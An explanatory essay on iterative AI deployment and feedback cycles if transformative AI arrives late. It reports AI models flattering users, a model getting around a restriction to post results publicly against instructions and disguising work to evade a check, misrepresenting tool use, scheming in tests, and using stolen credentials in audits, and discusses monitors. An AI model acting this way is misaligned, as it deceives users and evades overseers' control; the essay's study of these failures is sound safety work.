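# Iterative deployment if transformative AI arrives late

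## What iterative deployment is, and what a late arrival would change

Iterative deployment is a strategy for developing artificial intelligence in which a company releases systems one after another and uses what it learns from each to improve the next system and its safeguards. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Advocates give two main reasons for the strategy. They say that some faults appear only in use, because developers cannot foresee in a laboratory everything people will do with a system, and that society needs time to adjust to each level of capability before a higher one arrives.

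Both reasons depend on having time, so the strategy should be worth more if transformative AI arrives in the 2040s than if it arrives within a few years. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. "Late arrival" refers to the 2040s case, however sudden the last stretch of progress turns out to be. A feedback cycle is one round of release, observation, diagnosis, repair and re-release. Step size is how much more capable each released system is than the one before.

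### Deployment, release and access

Deploying a system means putting it to work on real tasks, while releasing it means giving people outside the company the system itself or a way to use it. A developer whose own engineers write code with an unreleased model has deployed that model without releasing it. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) is the fullest form of release, and outsiders then decide how to deploy the model. Many products fall in between, with the model staying on the developer's machines and customers using it over the internet.

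Only this hosted arrangement lets a developer run the whole feedback cycle with the public, because the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and withdraw the system if necessary. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. In 2022, Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering a hosted model before the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted launch. Serious research on social effects between stages takes weeks, months and sometimes years, according to the same paper.

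Staged access means opening a system first to staff, then to selected users, then to the public. It widens the audience for a single system, whereas iterative deployment moves from one system to the next, and a developer can do either without the other. Purely internal use can teach the developer a good deal but gives everyone else nothing to adjust to, so only half of the case for iterative deployment applies to it.

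### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

OpenAI first tried something of this kind in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It announced the model that February in *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019), but held back the full version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

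Between releases, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups and collected their results. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on alone. Its monitoring found some discussion of misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Staging the release could provide only limited time for this work, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

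OpenAI already had all four versions of GPT-2 while it was releasing them in stages. As far as the 2019 documents show, it used what it learned from the small versions to make publishing decisions, not to retrain the large one. The release was therefore staged, but the repair step of the feedback cycle was mostly missing.

By 2023 OpenAI was defending gradual release as general policy. *Planning for AGI and beyond* described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and proposed deploying weaker versions first so that humanity would not have only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argued that society "must have time to update and adjust" to increasingly capable AI. The company promised to release new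 systems to a steadily broadening group, and reported that it had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 between the end of training and public release.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning behind iterative deployment by contrasting two views of AI progress. In a "discontinuous" world, AGI arrives suddenly, when toy systems turn into world-changing ones, and the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, and that its handling of GPT-2 had followed the earlier view.

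Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, objected. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the 2019 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive abruptly. He worried that if people remember early caution as a mistake based on a bad theory, the burden of proof will fall on anyone who urges caution later. In his view, they would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

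The 2019 documents mostly support him. In the February announcement, OpenAI argued from the risk of misuse, not from a sudden jump to AGI. In the May update, it described staged release as a way to give people time to assess the models and to evaluate the effects of each stage. The term "staged release" first appears in that update, though. In February, OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and promised only to discuss it again in six months. Still, Brundage seems right that going slowly at first, and speeding up when the evidence allows, is a way of doing iterative deployment.

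OpenAI's 2025 document is also more guarded than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The company wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said that it might limit riskier systems to trusted users or restricted settings, or release only the tools those systems produced.

### Arrival date and takeoff

OpenAI's two worlds differ in how abruptly AI improves. They do not differ in when transformative AI comes, and people often confuse the two. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It can be gradual or abrupt whatever the date, though the common phrase "slow takeoff" sounds so much like "a long wait" that it invites the mistake. The combinations look like this:

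| | Gradual takeoff | Abrupt takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Arrival within a few years** | Few feedback cycles before human-level AI, more on the way past it | Few feedback cycles before human-level AI, almost none after |
| **Late arrival (2040s)** | Many feedback cycles before human-level AI, and more after | Many feedback cycles on weaker systems, then a jump that leaves little chance to learn |

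If transformative AI arrives late, its takeoff could still be slow or fast, and that speed may matter more than the arrival date for a strategy of learning step by step. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by OpenAI, said a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but it also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly.

The arrival date may also affect the speed of takeoff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, held in 2023 that an early arrival with a gradual takeoff was the safest of the four combinations of early or late arrival and gradual or fast takeoff. The blogger Scott Alexander set out one possible reason, without accepting it, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. If researchers work hard now, they find the easy improvements in method early, and further progress has to wait for bigger computers, which take time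 and money to build. If they hold back, the easy improvements remain undiscovered, and a later AI could find them all at once and improve very fast. If this argument is right, the reason for a late arrival matters, because twenty years of steady research on a hard problem would leave fewer improvements undiscovered than twenty years in which most people had stopped looking.

### Where the forecasts stand

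In late 2026, the most closely watched short-timeline forecasts moved even earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. The forecasters all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The revision rests on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

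Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and by October 2026 he thought it was two to three years away. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, Inc. Russia reported in November.

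Other groups give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, found a median of 2050 in its spring 2026 round, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast get a score?"), gives it as AI that beats a top-tenth professional at 90 percent of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. Lee compares this with the annual *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, making the prediction hard to mark right or wrong.

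AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its latest round, with 1,580 usable answers from December 2024, gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the researchers were asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, which is a good reason not to rely on any single median. In July 2026, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with a different set of tests defining each.

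None of these is a forecast of transformative AI in the sense of a change comparable to the industrial revolution. An automated researcher could arrive some years before large social change. Machines that outdo people at every task would probably cause that change, unless it had already happened.

One reason to doubt a late arrival is that the later median forecasts come from the kinds of forecasters whose recent records are poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were among those who underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Long-range forecasts have also moved earlier. AI Impacts'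 even-odds year was 2061 in 2016. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that the Metaculus crowd had expected human-like AI in 2040 only a year before.

This counts against a late arrival without ruling it out. Forecasters can underestimate eighteen months of progress and still be right about whether an obstacle will block it later. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow or level off for lack of data or energy, but also that it will continue or accelerate sharply. The AI Futures forecast also excludes a deliberate slowdown, which could delay transformative AI until the 2040s or later. A late arrival now looks like the less likely case, but it is still worth planning for.

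### What the extra years could buy

A late arrival makes iterative deployment more attractive because it allows smaller steps between releases or longer gaps. Suppose a developer releases a system every six months. It would make six releases if transformative AI arrives in three years, and forty if it arrives in twenty. If the total gain in capability is the same in both cases, the average step over twenty years is about a seventh as large. Alternatively, the developer could keep to six releases and wait more than three years between them.

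Critics of OpenAI have asked for both small changes between releases and time to adapt to each one. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. Astral Codex Ten argued that a company taking the argument about adaptation literally would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could from it, and then release another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

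A longer wait would also help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about risks comes in slowly while capabilities grow fast, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to the risks. Extra years would let the evidence catch up with capabilities. They would also give people who work on AI risk more time to gather resources and understand the problem before the critical period, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues.

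The claim to test is that a late arrival makes iterative deployment more valuable, because it allows more feedback cycles and gives institutions longer to adapt. Two things could undermine this claim. One is imperfect transfer, where transfer is how well a lesson from one system holds for a later, more capable one. The arithmetic assumed that each release adds the same amount of capability. If nine-tenths of the gain comes in one jump at the end, forty releases only divide the remaining tenth into smaller steps, and they may provide little information about systems after the jump.

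The other is complacency, in which caution falls further than a run of years without catastrophe justifies. Brundage and OpenAI disagree about something close to a small instance of this. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, the model did little visible harm, and six years later the company described its own care over the release as "outsized".

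## How a release produces a safety lesson

A feedback cycle can fail at any step, from the first real use of a system to the check that a fix has worked. OpenAI has described two such cycles in some detail, one with a public chatbot and one with a model that only its own staff could use.

### A public cycle: the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within five days.

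A release exposes a model that has passed the developer's own checks to unscripted requests from users, and produces a record of how it responds. OpenAI's checks had included fixed sets of test questions, safety tests, hands-on sessions with internal experts and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company looks at their ratings and usage. Results on the test questions were mostly good, and the users in the A/B test liked the model. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

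The rollout took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. Exposure fails to reveal a fault when too few people try a system, or when they are too unlike its eventual users. It can also be too broad, so that a fault reaches everyone before anyone notices it.

Detection means noticing from the record of use that something is wrong. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. Users had been complaining in public, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. The A/B test had also recorded users' reactions, but only as totals, such as the number of thumbs-up ratings. People often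 like agreeable answers, so the totals made a sycophantic model look like an improvement. A developer can therefore collect plenty of data and still miss a problem if it measures the wrong thing.

Diagnosis means looking for the cause of the reported problem. OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, then published a more specific account on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score and made other changes that each looked good alone. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main part of the score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

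The diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI did not show that it was right. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the fault went away. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. If he is right, a developer that only adjusts the mix of training signals has learned too narrow a lesson.

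OpenAI began repairing the model before it had finished diagnosing the problem. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is quick because the developer does not need to know the cause, but it also brings back any faults the older version had.

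Checking the repair should produce evidence that the fault is gone, and this is the weakest part of the public record. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it had not tracked sycophancy in its launch tests, and its two accounts contain no measurements from before and after the rollback. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler argued that OpenAI should have had tests for sycophancy, and asked what they would have shown and whether the problem had really gone away.

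The last step, wider access, hardly applied, because the update had already gone to everyone. OpenAI instead announced new conditions for future launches. It would add sycophancy tests, block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when the A/B results looked good, and in some cases run a trial with volunteers first. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticized OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

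OpenAI also learned that many users had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a focus of its safety work.

### An internal cycle: the long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a cycle that took place entirely inside the company, with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring.

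Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction in their working environment, but the new one often kept trying. In one case it got around a restriction on outside access and posted its results publicly, although its instructions were to share them only within the company. In another it disguised part of its work so that an automatic check would not block it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. Its safeguards were also poorly suited to the model because they checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable-looking actions could lead to something that nobody would have approved.

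OpenAI quickly took down the public post, but other people had already used its method in their own work. This did no evident harm, since the post described a better way to train a small language model. If the post had contained dangerous information, removing it would have been too late, even though the model itself had never left the company.

The company paused access and worked on the model and its safeguards. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the new one to retain them better. It built a monitor that follows a whole run, checks for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also made long runs easier for users to inspect. It turned the incidents into new tests, and reported that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use. If test results did not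 track behavior in use, a developer could train a model to pass the new tests and learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI said the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It gave no counts, and it acknowledged that the model does not always try the same thing again in a replay. This is still a better check than the one after the GPT-4o rollback, because it compares behavior before and after on similar tasks. But the replayed situations resembled those that had prompted the repairs, so the test provides little evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet.

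OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not say how long the pause had lasted, but retraining a model and building a monitor take much more work than restoring an old version. A developer that has to release something every few months may be tempted to rush that work.

### Deployment Simulation

Both cycles started with a failure in use. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Deployment Simulation, a method that uses conversations from one release to forecast how the next model will behave before anyone outside has access to it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

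1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model, working from fixed instructions, counts how often each listed kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
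5. After the release, the same grader counts misbehavior in real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

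The best-known result is that the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 percent of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the figure in its summary without any restriction, but it comes from only 13 cases. Each case is one kind of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The comparison was with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Including the smaller changes makes the advantage look more modest:

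| Size of change in real use | Deployment Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Large changes are worth examining separately because they matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model. When the researchers included other kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, accuracy on large changes was 84 percent. However, nine of the 13 cases come from releases that they studied only afterward. The other four come from GPT-5.4, and the method predicted all four correctly. The researchers fixed those forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six errors were ties on extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures from any of the models and so gave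 no basis for predicting the direction of change.

Predicting how often something will happen is harder than predicting whether it will become more common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared Deployment Simulation with the assumption that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but it was not more accurate overall. Where the rate changed substantially, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

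The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. But when they went back to GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, they found that their audit would have caught the behavior before release.

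The method also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests.

Simulating agents, which act through software tools, is harder because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. When that model had all this information, a model trying to tell the simulated runs from real ones was wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

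Deployment Simulation lets a developer fix some faults before users meet them, so the developer can learn more from each release with less harm to users. The method still relies on conversations from the previous release. People may ask a much more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. It should therefore work best when each model is only slightly more capable than the last, as a late arrival of transformative AI would allow.

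### Which harms a release reveals

How quickly a failure shows up in use depends first on how often it occurs. If it occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A simulation of one million conversations has a little under a 10 percent chance of finding a failure that happens once in ten million. In their study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues could confidently rule out only new kinds of misalignment that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, and only by assuming that their audit would catch anything that appeared ten times in the sample.

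Real use involves far more conversations than a simulation. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message a week, a failure at exactly that rate would occur 2,500 times a week. But the developer learns nothing from those failures unless somebody recognizes one and reports it, or a monitor catches it. Visibility therefore matters as much as frequency:

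| Kind of harm | Example | When ordinary use reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent and visible | Obvious flattery | Within days |
| Rare | A failure once in ten million conversations | After very heavy use, if someone notices |
| Delayed | Harm from relying on a chatbot for personal advice | Perhaps months later, when newer models may be in use |
| Diffuse | Slightly worse beliefs about health across many users | Seldom from individual complaints |
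| Concealed | A model hiding how it completed a task | Only if a monitor or an investigator catches it |

One fault can cause several of these harms. OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's flattery within three days, but recognizing it did not show what had happened to people who had acted on bad advice. Fortune (2025) reported that a sycophantic chatbot could reinforce users' mistaken beliefs about health and money. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy followed a New York Times article about chatbot answers that had sent people "spiraling". A developer that counted only the days between release and rollback would miss such harm, and might think its feedback cycle was faster than it was.

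Concealed harm is more troubling, because longer use may not reveal it. The long-running model had openly described its attempt to get around the automatic check, both in comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Williams and colleagues also let their grader read models' reasoning when looking for deception, and warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. If that happens, a developer could run many more feedback cycles and still miss the most important failures.

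### Lessons that do not need a release

Developers have other ways to look for harms that ordinary use reveals poorly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, compares three sources of evidence. Fixed tests let a developer compare successive models, notice when a known problem returns, and check whether a repair worked. But they cover only known risks, as the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна noted in its report on the post.

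When a model recognizes a fixed test, the results can make it look safer or less safe than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in a test than in roughly comparable real use.

Real use covers a wider range of tasks and can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. The problems it reveals depend on what people ask and what the monitors can detect. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers don't use models the way everyone else does, which further limits what internal use can reveal.

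In an adversarial audit, AI agents with plenty of computing power keep changing a task and its setting to make a model misbehave. OpenAI uses these audits for failures that are too rare to appear in normal use or too serious to wait for. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials and fabricated records. The audits cannot measure how often such failures happen in real use, so developers need to observe real use as well.

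OpenAI could have learned much of the sycophancy lesson without a public release. Its published principles for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, and its testers had sensed something was wrong. A suitable test would probably have caught the flattery, but it would not have shown how many people had come to depend on ChatGPT for personal advice, because that depended on how the public used it.

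The long-running model is a harder case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, connects its behavior to its training. OpenAI had trained it not to give up, and it kept going when it reached the limits of its environment. On that reading, the company could have expected trouble and tested for it. The public post of the model's results happened during an internal evaluation on a standard benchmark, so longer and more realistic tests might have revealed the problem before staff began using the model. OpenAI replies, correctly, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. This is a good argument for limited, monitored use, but the company learned this lesson without giving the public access.

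Some lessons about concealment have come only from the laboratory. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes experiments with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, in situations where a model might deliberately withhold or distort information relevant to its task. Models from several companies did so. Training two OpenAI models to reason about rules against scheming reduced it from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases in one and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognize tests might have distorted the results. OpenAI also thought the models then in use had little opportunity to cause significant harm by scheming, so waiting for public incidents would have taught it little about the problem.

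## What extra years add to the learning

If transformative AI arrives in the 2040s, a developer could use the extra years to run more feedback cycles, make each system only slightly more capable than the last, or finish each repair before releasing anything new. It cannot do all of these fully, because filling the extra years with releases leaves no more time between them for repairs than before.

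### A worked example

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward.

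Suppose that transformative AI would score 60 points more than today's best model. The number is purely illustrative. At 15 points a year, developers would get there in four years. If they took 18 years instead, progress would average about 3.3 points a year, and they could divide up the time in different ways:

| | 4 years, quarterly releases | 18 years, quarterly releases | 18 years, 16 releases |
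| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of releases | 16 | 72 | 16 |
| Average step | 3.75 points | 0.83 points | 3.75 points |
| Time between releases | 3 months | 3 months | 13.5 months |

Repairs benefit under either 18-year schedule because capabilities grow more slowly each year. During a six-month repair, the best systems gain about 1.7 points in the 18-year case, compared with 7.5 in the four-year case. If a company spaced out its releases while capabilities kept growing at 15 points a year, it would have time to finish the repair, but its next system would be much further ahead of the one it had repaired.

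Real steps vary in size. After OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, twelve models set new records up to June 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. The average gain was 2.2 points, but o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3. Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is about six points wide, so a developer aiming for steps of 0.83 points could hardly use the index to check that it had kept to them.

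The index does not measure the distance to transformative AI. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's staff wrote that they had no human baseline and no score they could equate with AGI. Equal steps on the index may also bring unequal changes in what a system can do. When Epoch AI converts index values into expected benchmark scores, a small rise in the index greatly raises the expected score on some benchmarks. If a dangerous skill follows the same pattern, a model could acquire it in a step of less than one point.

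The example also depends on steady progress, and a plateau followed by a jump would remove the gain from smaller steps. If the index rose by only 10 points over 17 years and then by 50 in the last year, the last four quarterly releases would each add 12.5 points, more than three times the step in the four-year case.

### Diminishing returns

Even if progress is steady, a developer will probably learn less from the seventieth cycle than from the seventh, because common faults turn up first. If each cycle has a chance q of revealing a given fault, and every repair is permanent, the chance that the fault is still undiscovered after n cycles is (1 − q)ⁿ.

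| Chance of discovery per cycle | Undiscovered after 16 cycles | Undiscovered after 72 cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Less than 0.01% | Practically none |
| 10% | 19% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 85% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 93% |

Extra cycles help most with faults that are fairly hard to find. Developers would find the obvious ones within 16 cycles anyway, and would still miss most of the very hard ones after 72. The calculation also overstates the benefit of extra cycles, since new systems bring new faults and old ones can return.

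Better detection can reveal more faults than extra cycles. If researchers raised the chance of discovering a fault in each cycle from 1 to 5 percent, 16 cycles would leave 44 percent of such faults undiscovered, slightly fewer than 72 cycles would leave at 1 percent. Better detection matters most for concealed misbehavior, where the chance of discovery may be close to zero. A developer that used the extra years to improve its monitors and audits could therefore learn more than one that only released more systems.

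### When early deployment pays

When people learn about AI systems by using them, a harmful system does damage while they are finding out that it is harmful. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) uses a two-period model to weigh this damage against the value of what people learn.

A regulator acting for society as a whole chooses how widely to adopt AI in an early period and again in a later one. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability m the technology is harmful, in which case full adoption also causes damage d in each period, where d is larger than b. Partial adoption reduces the benefit and the damage in proportion.

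The regulator can discover harm only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the later period equals the share of AI adopted in the early one. For example, if the regulator initially sees a 40 percent probability of harm, adopting at half scale and observing no harm lowers it to 25 percent.

Gans gives the later period slightly less weight than the early one, using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. To represent a late arrival, one can extend his model by replacing δ with a weight W that may be larger than 1. W is large when many years remain in which to benefit from the lesson or suffer from the mistake.

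Start with reversible adoption, meaning use that people can scale back once they find harm. If the regulator adopts fully at the start, it expects b − md in the early period. It continues only if the technology proves safe, which has probability 1 − m. The total expected payoff is

b − md + W(1 − m)b,

and this is positive if m is below (1 + W)b / (d + Wb).

If adoption is irreversible, the regulator cannot go below its early level of use even after discovering harm. Moving from almost full to full adoption brings an expected b − md per extra unit in the early period. The regulator learns almost nothing from this last step, because nearly full adoption would probably have revealed any harm already. But if the technology is harmful, the regulator loses d − b on each extra unit throughout the later period. Full early adoption is therefore best only if b − md ≥ Wm(d − b), which means m ≤ b /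 ((1 + W)d − Wb).

The two limits move in opposite directions as the later period gains weight. With b = 1 and d = 4, they are:

| Weight of the later period (W) | Highest m for full early adoption, reversible | Highest m for full early adoption, irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

A longer horizon favors full early deployment only where people can undo it. If a technology has an even chance of being harmful and its adoption is reversible, the regulator expects to lose 1 in the early period. With W = 1 it expects to gain only 0.5 later, so the trial isn't worthwhile. With W = 10 it expects to gain 5, so the trial is worthwhile. If adoption is irreversible, a longer later period also prolongs any damage.

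A trial can still be worthwhile in the irreversible case. If the probability of harm is 10 percent, full early adoption is best when W = 1, and 60 percent adoption is best when W = 10. The exact share depends on Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to use. If a small trial revealed harm nearly as well as a large one, the regulator should start with a much smaller share.

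The January 2024 proof copy of Gans's paper gives a different condition for reversible adoption from the one used here. Its denominator is d − δb, but the proof copy's own payoff, b − md + δ(1 − m)b, gives d + δb. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ close to 1, the printed condition would allow full adoption up to a probability of about 0.67, where the expected loss is about 1.3. The proof copy's formula for the best partial share also does not follow from its payoff, so the 60 percent above is calculated directly from the payoff. The general argument still holds after both corrections, and the abstract of the version Gans published in 2025 repeats it.

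### Which deployments people can undo

Many cases lie between a hosted chatbot, which its developer can withdraw, and published weights, which nobody can recall. A company can switch off an AI system that handles its accounts, but if it has dismissed its accountants, it cannot quickly return to the old way. Such dependence tends to grow with time. A technology that people could easily have given up after two years may be very hard to remove after 18, so if transformative AI arrives late, reversible adoption could become irreversible in the meantime. With W = 10, that change would lower the highest acceptable probability of harm from 0.79 to 0.03.

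Knowledge is even harder to take back. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a developer that learns about a technology's harms only by developing it further. They treat that development as irreversible because people who have learned to build something will always know how. They recommend a hard limit on development, which a regulator should move only as its own evidence about safety changes. If they are right, withdrawing a product does not reverse the whole feedback cycle, because rivals can still use what the product showed to be possible.

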